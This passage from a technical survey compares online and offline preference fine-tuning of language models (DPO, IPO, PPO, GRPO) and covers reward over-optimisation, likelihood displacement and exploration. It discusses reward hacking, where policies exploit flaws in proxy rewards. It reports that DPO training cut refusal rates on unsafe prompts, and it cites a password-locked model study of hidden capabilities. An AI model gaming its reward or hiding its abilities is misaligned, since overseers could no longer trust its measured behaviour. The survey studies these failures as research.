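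In the offline run, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online run, a proxy preference model of the same size trained on those pairs and then labelled the policy's own responses. Both runs started from the same model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on both preferred and rejected responses.

They repeated this on four datasets: summaries, helpful conversations, harmless conversations and users' votes from Chat Arena. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often against a fixed strong policy. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, by a larger margin for summaries and helpful conversations than for the other two.

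If anything, the experimental setup favoured the offline runs. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but used a single setting online. The offline labels were also more accurate because they came directly from the gold model, while the online labels came from a smaller model that imitated it.

### Replaying the data in shuffled order

One possible explanation is coverage, meaning that the online run's pairs might include useful responses that the stored data lack. The online policy trained on 128,000 pairs, 32 at each of 4,000 steps, and the policy generating them changed steadily throughout. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from the online run and used them as a fixed dataset for a new offline run.

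Training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run, so the researchers shuffled the pairs without changing the responses or labels. On most of the datasets, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, so coverage alone doesn't explain the gap. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance fell once the order was thoroughly mixed. The pairs therefore need to come from a fairly recent policy, though not necessarily the current one.

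A simple calculation may explain why the order could matter. At the penalty setting that Tang and colleagues normally used, 0.1, the IPO loss is lowest when the winner's log-ratio is 5 higher than the loser's. If a policy with free logits starts by giving each of two responses a probability of 0.3, reaching that margin raises the winner's probability to 0.90. If each response starts at 0.001, as responses from late in the online run might under the starting model, the winner's probability rises only to 0.012 at that margin, so the policy still rarely writes either response even though it has learned which is better.

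To see whether the loss function caused the gap, the researchers repeated the comparison with best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy on the winning response and ignores the losing one. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, but the shuffled replay now roughly matched the online run. This fits the calculation, because fine-tuning keeps raising the winner's probability until the policy writes it about as often as it appears in the data. The order of the training data may therefore matter mainly for losses like those of DPO and IPO, which train on the difference between two responses.

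Chat Arena was an exception in both tests. With IPO, the shuffled replay came close to online training there, and with best-of-2, ordinary offline training matched or slightly outperformed online training. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the preferred responses may be enough for that dataset.

### Better responses, better classifiers and larger policies

Offline training might also do worse because the stored responses are poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy write both responses in each pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. This conflicts with the theory of IPO, which predicts a policy better than the one that wrote the data. The theory assumes that the data cover every possible response, but a highly trained policy writes only a narrow range of them.

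Further tests suggested that similarity to the starting model's own responses matters more than quality. One dataset paired responses from an early online policy, after 800 steps, with responses from the final policy. It didn't help, even though the paired responses clearly differed in quality. Pairs that included a response from the starting model worked much better, about as well as the original data. The original responses were also close to what the starting model would write, because that model had learned to imitate them.

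Label accuracy was another possible explanation. The proxy preference model ranked about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policies' implicit rewards peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also more accurate on the online policy's new responses, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the stored data. It may be more accurate partly because it takes both responses as input together, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each separately.

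The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, but they ranked slightly under half of the stored pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. No policy ranked its own samples significantly better than chance, although the optimal policy would rank them perfectly if the gold model's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model.

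Tang and colleagues last tested whether larger policies would close the gap, by training policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same proxy. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank slowly with policy size, and the results don't show whether it would close. The shuffled replay came much closer to online training on two of the three datasets tested, so for larger models coverage may explain more of the gap and data order less.

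These results come from T5 models that are small by current standards. The tests used prompts from the training data, so they don't show how the policies handle new prompts. The study also didn't run PPO, because PPO needs samples from the model being trained and has no obvious offline version. It therefore measures the effect of fresh samples rather than PPO's advantage over DPO.

### When fresh samples help

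In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples help, and included PPO in their experiments. They designed two tasks based on response length. In one, shorter was always better, so the best responses were rare under the reference policy. In the other, the best length was the dataset average, a length the reference policy already produced often.

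The experiments varied the age of the samples by having the policy write between 64 and 256 responses at a time, then updating it on 64 per step. With larger batches, the policy had changed more by the time it trained on the last samples. PPO learned faster and did better with fresher samples when short responses were best, but freshness made little difference when average responses were best.

A third task also rewarded short responses, but most of its preference data consisted of artificially shortened text, unlike what the reference policy wrote. Fresher samples again helped, and they made a larger difference in proxy reward than before. In a more realistic test on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions, Pythia 1.4B also did better with fresher samples when trained with two other online methods.

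These results suggest an explanation for the Chat Arena exception. If the starting model already wrote the kind of response that users preferred, fresh samples would have added little. Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

Reusing samples did less harm than training on outdated ones. With PPO, eight updates per sample worked about as well as one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's built-in limit on updates from outdated samples. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples, which has no such limit, improved with two updates per sample, but too much reuse made it worse.

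DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses, which fine-tuning on preferred responses doesn't do. In the experiments, DPO did much better than this fine-tuning when the best responses were rare under the reference policy, and about as well when they were common. In a small artificial problem, adding a term that lowered the probability of rejected responses made a fine-tuning method perform as well as IPO.

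When training makes a rejected response less likely, the preferred one doesn't always become more likely. In the artificial problem, IPO made preferred responses more likely when there were few prompts. With many prompts, it made both responses less likely and moved the probability to responses outside the data. DPO did the same with a Pythia 1.4B policy trained on AlpacaFarm, but made preferred responses more likely with a Mistral 7B policy trained on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues think this is because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability, which a large enough policy can tell apart.

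Online DPO, which used a learned reward model to rank fresh samples from the model being trained, gave the best results. In both tasks where short responses were best, it learned faster and performed better than offline DPO and PPO. All the methods performed similarly when average-length responses were best. Tajwar and colleagues caution that these results don't mean online DPO will always beat PPO.

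Stored responses can be more useful than fresh ones early in training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes two-round experiments with every combination of stored and fresh responses. In the paper's interpretation, fresh responses worked better for Llama 3 from the start and for Zephyr after a round of training on stored responses, while Phi-2 learned more from stored responses throughout. Phi-2 is the smallest of the three models, so its own samples may have contained few good responses.

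### Closing the gap between the model and the data

Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, to study the mismatch between the responses in a dataset and those a model generates. They treated the more helpful response in a pair as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset whose responses differ from those in SafeRLHF.

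The table gives the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a published model trained for safety. The two filters were applied one after the other.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
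| The same, without pairs where both were unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs where both were safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Repeated DPO on fresh samples, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Repeated DPO on fresh samples, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |

Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data. But the fine-tuning also taught the model safe answers directly, so part of the gain would probably have appeared even without the smaller mismatch. The same fine-tuning also made PPO's responses more helpful.

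Filtering also helped DPO. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses improved both scores. Removing pairs with two safe responses raised safety further but made the model much less helpful, as one would expect, since helpfulness decided the preference only in those pairs.

In repeated DPO, the fine-tuned model generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them. Each round's policy generated the next round's responses and served as its reference policy. After two rounds, the safety rate reached 99.7%, slightly above PPO's, but helpfulness stayed near −3 in all four rounds. Training on fresh samples therefore closed the safety gap with PPO but not the helpfulness gap. The cause of this gap is unclear because repeated DPO and PPO still differed in their loss and many training settings.

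### Separating fresh samples from better labels

Online training usually combines fresh responses with labels from a separate model. The shuffled replay kept those labels and changed only the order in which the policy saw the pairs. Most of the online advantage disappeared, so the labels alone weren't enough to produce the full advantage, at least for small T5 policies trained with IPO.

Lin and colleagues instead used repeated DPO in both runs and changed only the labeller. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and trained an explicit reward model on the same data. In each later round, they sampled eight responses from the policy for each new prompt. They scored these responses with the explicit reward model in one run and the DPO policy's implicit reward in the other, then trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

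On AlpacaEval, offline DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two more rounds raised it to 11.13% with the implicit reward as labeller and 13.86% with the explicit one. New prompts and fresh samples with implicit labels added about 1 point, and switching to the explicit labeller added another 2.7, nearly three-quarters of the total gain from the extra rounds. That share is uncertain because it comes from one small model, and Lin and colleagues give no error margins for these win rates.

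Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also argue that the explicit model is a key part of the advantage. They trained 1.4B and 2.8B Pythia models, with a reward model based on Mistral 7B as the gold judge. The explicit preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, with one extra layer. Three rounds of DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes, and the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one on newly generated responses.

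That comparison changes both the responses and the labeller. Zhang and colleagues built on it with a method that trains on the stored responses but replaces each label with the explicit model's estimated probability that a rater would prefer the first response. They report that it outperforms other offline methods and performs about as well as repeated DPO while taking about 42% less training time. If this holds up, a policy can gain much of the benefit of a separate preference model without generating new responses.

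The gain may not come entirely from more accurate ranking. A label of 70% gives DPO a finite target (an implicit-reward gap of about 0.85), while a single recorded choice does not. The preference model also comes from a separate helper language model, which could have strengths the policy lacks. But the result is hard to reconcile with the shuffled replay, which also used labels from a separate model. The replay used the policy's own samples, yes-or-no labels and much older models, and any of these could explain the difference.

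Some online methods use an existing language model as the labeller. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the best-known version, online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each step, the policy writes two responses, the labeller picks the better one, and DPO, IPO or SLiC updates the policy. This avoids the cost of continual human labelling. But the labeller's judgements add preference information that offline DPO doesn't have, so an advantage over offline DPO wouldn't show that fresh samples help on their own.

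More informative feedback may improve results further. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the outside model give a numerical reward instead of choosing the better response. These rewards agreed with human judgements more often than the model's choices did. Policies trained on these rewards outperformed those trained with online AI feedback and those trained with online RLHF, on MT-Bench and in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

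### How much of the gap disappears

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the HH-RLHF conversations. On a reward model not used in training, offline DPO scored an average of 0.611, repeated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Fresh samples therefore closed about 63% of the gap between offline DPO and PPO. In GPT-4's direct comparisons, PPO beat offline DPO 42% to 30% and repeated DPO 36% to 28%, with the rest tied. Fresh samples closed much less of the gap on difficult programming problems.

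Later work found a smaller remaining difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt instead of training a value function. Fully online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on both tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks, and both methods did much better than offline DPO. Most of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO therefore came from offline training rather than from DPO's loss.

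The same paper tested semi-online DPO, in which the model that generates responses receives the policy's latest parameters only periodically. It did nearly as well as fully online DPO, which agrees with the finding that lightly shuffled replay did no harm. Semi-online DPO also makes online training more practical, because generating responses and updating the policy no longer have to alternate at every step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an option that needs even less compute, which is to generate one batch of the model's own responses before training and mix it with existing data. Those samples become outdated as the policy changes.

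*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) extends these comparisons to protein structure prediction. It compares online and offline DPO, with an external evaluator, or oracle, supplying the feedback. On one protein, the two methods performed about equally with a budget of 100 evaluations. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. Online DPO used its evaluations on the model's own predictions as the model improved, as the theory of repeated sampling recommends.

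Offline DPO can fail to prevent bad outputs that appear in no stored pair. In a small audio task from *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a model must write sound settings in a fixed format. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO often broke the format on unfamiliar requests. GRPO kept it in every case, even with no KL penalty, because each badly formatted sample immediately received a negative reward. That reward came from an exact rule, so it was correct even for outputs unlike any in the training data, whereas a learned reward model's scores may not be.

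Fresh samples also take more compute to produce, and a weak model may gain little from them. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO scored 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and about 49.8% for standard DPO. The paper attributes the reversal to the fact that the larger model could write enough correct solutions for training to reinforce.

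## Over-optimisation measured during training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, judged responses from many stages of training to find where over-optimisation begins. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, as Tang and colleagues later did.

### A law for reinforcement learning

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of those labels. PPO then trained a GPT-3 policy against one proxy at a time, mostly without a KL penalty. The gold model also scored the policy's responses during training, but PPO never used those scores.

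As training went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This law fitted the gold reward well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the improvement fades. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

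In an invented case with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward is 1.00 at a KL of 1 and 1.45 at a KL of 4. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b\ln d$, which reaches zero at $d = e^{1.5} = 4.48$. The gold reward peaks there at 1.79, at a KL of about 20. It falls to 1.35 at a KL of 64 and to zero near a KL of 148, where the policy is no better than before training. Under this law, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, the gold reward returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

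Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$. In the invented case, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL of 41 and raises its height to 2.24. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL.

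Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If scores are normally distributed and noise makes up a fifth of the variance in proxy scores, a 5-point rise in the proxy still brings a 4-point rise in gold reward on average. For gold reward to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about the responses that training favours. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which therefore rates very long answers too highly.

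### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training Pythia models of three sizes on summarisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human-written ones in the data set.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Many runs with a weak penalty performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The same pattern appeared with Gemma 2 2B and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

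The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, did worst. With the same settings, it moved much further from the reference policy than the larger models and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The experiments included no larger models, so they don't show whether much larger ones would still have the problem.

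Rafailov and colleagues also found that length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward of a model's own summaries when the model was weaker, and when the KL divergence was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one that can't move far from the reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates preferred summaries from rejected ones. A version of DPO with a correction for length still over-optimised, possibly more than standard DPO.

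With win rates in place of gold reward, Gao and colleagues' law fitted the curves with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Gao and colleagues had found that form for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. The fit is therefore good evidence that quality rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but it does little to support the logarithm in their formula.

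Similar over-optimisation curves can have different causes in PPO and DPO. PPO searches among the policy's own responses and finds ones that the reward model overrates. DPO can move probability to responses outside its preference data, because its loss is computed only on the stored pairs and does not determine how probable other responses become.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's built-in restraint fades. Let $m$ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. Near the start of training, where $m$ is close to zero, the DPO loss for a pair is approximately

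$$0.69 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta m + \tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2 m^2$$

The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the squared term limits it. If the current policy had generated the pairs, the squared term's gradient would match that of a KL penalty, up to a constant. With stored pairs, the two match only near the reference policy. Further away, the squared term restrains only responses that the reference policy would generate, and part of its gradient lowers the probability of both winners and losers. In a problem with four possible responses and a low $\beta$, the squared term's gradient pointed away from that of the KL penalty.

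### When preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on a gap between log-probabilities, so preferred responses can become less likely during training, as they did in some of Tajwar and colleagues' runs. Some of this decrease is unavoidable.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training raises the better one to 0.9 and lowers the other to 0.1. The average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference policy falls by 0.51, even though the better response has become more likely. Any move away from the reference policy lowers this average. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO. This makes the preferred responses resemble the reference policy's own, so their average log-probability has to fall during DPO too. Rafailov and colleagues compared this fall with win rates on held-out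 prompts and found that quality improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only later.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

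"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" describes experiments that trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word responses. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" took its place. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words that gained most.

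The geometry of the output layer may explain this. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, and a word becomes more likely when the hidden representation of the text moves in that word's direction. In a simplified case, each list has only one number, running from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to move the representation in the affirmative direction. If the three words start with probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05, a move of 2 units changes them to 0.01, 0.23 and 0.77. The loss improves because "No" is now 39 times as likely as "Never", up from 5 times, but the model now answers "Yes" most of the time.

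Something similar can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two responses to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

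In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal over another, much as OLMo learned to prefer "No" over "Never". The models had written all the responses themselves, so a mismatch between the data and the starting model can't be the cause. But the pairs stayed fixed during training. A method that kept sampling from the model would have produced harmful answers once they became common, and an accurate reward model would have given them low scores.

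To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES from their theory. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden representations at every position in the winner, and $H_l$ the same sum for the loser. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They took groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores and trained on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred responses lost, while low-scoring groups made them more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other had no such predictive value.

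For the unsafe prompts, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Training with DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping all the pairs and adding a fine-tuning term for preferred responses to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised them less. Neither result measures helpfulness, because every prompt was unsafe and a model that refused everything would have had a perfect refusal rate.

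### Restraining the policy

The usual defence against over-optimisation is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. PPO with a penalty settled at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold reward was no higher than that of an unpenalised run at the same divergence. In the invented case, a well-chosen penalty could hold the policy near its peak of 1.79 but couldn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on their training settings.

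Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is the wrong restraint because it lets the probability of rare responses increase enormously. If rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's reference probability by about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself instead of its logarithm. This lowers the limit to about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. With rewards up to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is roughly 22,000 with the KL penalty alone and 11 with the added penalty.

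In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a reward model that scored C $\ln 31$ above B led PPO to give C a probability of 0.62. With the same scores and the added chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.52, 0.23 and 0.25. If C is really no better than B, this policy's value under the original KL-regularised objective is 0.45, far better than PPO's −0.52 but still below the untrained policy's 0.55. If C really is as good as its score, the value is 1.31, compared with a maximum of 1.61.

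DPO needs only a small change to include this penalty. Wherever the loss has $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the new method, $\chi$PO, has

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

$\chi$PO also clips the difference between the two rewards in a pair. Huang and colleagues prove that its shortfall against any chosen policy $\pi$ depends on how well the data cover that policy, rather than how well they cover every policy the network could represent. With $n$ comparisons, the shortfall shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under $\pi$.

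The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the pairs and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for every possible response. If the data compare only A with B, the new loss still sets a single condition on those two, and only the limit on the range prevents C from taking almost all the probability.

Nguyen and colleagues propose importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. They multiply each pair's loss by

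$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy would write count for more. If the policy has halved the probability of both responses, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. Very large weights would make training unstable, so the method limits them.

They compared the remedies using Llama 3.2 3B. On summaries judged by a gold reward model, with $\beta = 0.01$, standard DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, as did the versions with a fine-tuning term or a length correction. Importance sampling and $\chi$PO avoided the decline. The next table gives results for chat models with $\beta = 0.05$. The first two columns are win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, and the last two come from models trained on UltraFeedback.

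| Method | Win rate, reward model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance sampling | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

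Importance sampling beat standard DPO on all four measures, by about 3 points in the first two columns. $\chi$PO beat DPO only on AlpacaEval, so its stronger guarantee didn't lead to a general improvement at this setting.

The weights provide no information about responses missing from the data, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit resembles early stopping. As the average probability ratio falls during training, the stored pairs lose weight and the updates shrink. On summaries, the policy settled near $d = 5.5$, a KL of about 30. Stopping without a separate validation set is still useful because DPO's training statistics give little warning of over-optimisation. After controlling for model size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between win rate and either the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward.

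### Correcting the reward

The other remedies try to make the reward more accurate. An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons. Where they disagree about a new response, they are probably extrapolating, so a developer can use the lowest score. If three models placed C 0, 1 and 3.4 points above B, PPO would get no extra reward for writing C rather than B. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if the mistake comes from the shared data. Rafailov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

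Refreshed labels, which are new comparisons of the current policy's responses, deal with the shared data directly. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a retrained reward model, would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold reward. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the reward at $d = 4.48$ from 1.79 to 4.28, because each round would restart on the steep part of the curve.

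This is predicted rather than measured, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds. The formula also implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

A less demanding option is to remove a known bias from the reward, such as a preference for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and an explicit reward model, and subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

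Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels during training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the change as optimisation pressure moving from one flaw in the reward to another. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Accuracy may also have dropped simply because shorter answers left the model less room to work out the facts.

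They distinguish this problem from ordinary over-optimisation, where the proxy stays fixed, because here the correction itself creates the failure. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably separate successful corrections from harmful ones, even if the true rewards are known, because the outcome also depends on what the new policy generates. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out the problem.

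The length-corrected DPO model in the table above may be another example. It did 2 points better than standard DPO according to the reward model, but 13 points worse according to GPT-4.

### Is either method safer at equal KL?

No experiment here runs PPO and DPO from the same model with the same gold judge. Gao and colleagues scored GPT-3 models with a reward model, while Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare Pythia models, so overlaying their curves would tell us little. The closest evidence is Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline IPO, in which online training generally did better at equal KL. This supports training on fresh samples, but it supports PPO only indirectly.

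Comparing methods at equal KL divergence may also be unfair. Suppose a policy learns to begin every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand answers. This adds 6.9 to the KL divergence and changes nothing important. If the policy instead raises the probability of a dangerous answer from 0.001 to 0.1, the KL divergence is only 0.37. Judged by KL, a method will therefore look inefficient if it changes style freely, and can look safe even if it does rare but serious damage.

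Gao and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they compared PPO with best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only 5.9, and PPO needed far more KL both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. PPO was therefore less efficient by that measure, but it reached a higher peak gold reward. They advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look much more alike, but that comparison doesn't carry over to DPO, whose only proxy is its own implicit reward.

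## Task experiments: which method brings out more of a model's ability

Capability elicitation makes a model's occasional successes reliable. If the model lacks a fact or technique that a problem requires, training has to supply it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts to distinguish these cases. Under its definitions, a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across typical inputs for a task, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

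The distinction is blurry because an ordinary language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can already write any proof or program. Training depends on whether correct answers are common enough to turn up.

### Finding a success to reinforce

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For 64 samples, that chance is 47% when the success rate is 1%, but only 0.6% when the rate is 0.01%.

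PPO explores only by sampling from the policy. A reward model might give a proof a high score, but the score has no effect if the policy never writes that proof. Partial credit can help, because rewarding nearly correct answers may make fully correct ones more common. With an all-or-nothing reward, a batch of 64 failures all get the same score, so the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others.

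The KL-regularised objective would allow a much larger improvement. Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1, incorrect ones get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so a model that was right once in a billion attempts would be right about a third of the time. But PPO would need around a billion samples to produce the first correct answer.

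Offline DPO can train on a correct answer that the policy would almost never write, since the answer can come from a stored pair. But the answer may still be rare after training, as in the earlier calculation where a winner's probability rose only from 0.001 to 0.012.

### Deliberate exploration

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call ordinary online sampling "passive exploration" and prove that it can fail. Their example has two possible responses, and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. Online DPO can then run for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds without coming close to the optimal policy. That is about 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. They add that PPO fails here too, even though it trains on its own samples.

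A weaker penalty makes the problem worse because it lets the optimal policy rely on rarer responses. At $\beta = 0.01$, making a one-in-100,000 response almost certain adds a penalty of only $0.01 \times \ln 100{,}000$, or 0.12 reward points. If the response scores one point higher than the alternative, the gain easily outweighs the penalty, but the policy will need about 100,000 samples to find it.

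Their method, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. A rater picks the better one, and training then minimises the DPO loss on all the pairs so far, plus an exploration term:

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)\big) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

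Here $\tilde y_i$ are the reference policy's responses and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. Minimising the second term makes the reference policy's usual responses less likely, which moves probability to other responses.

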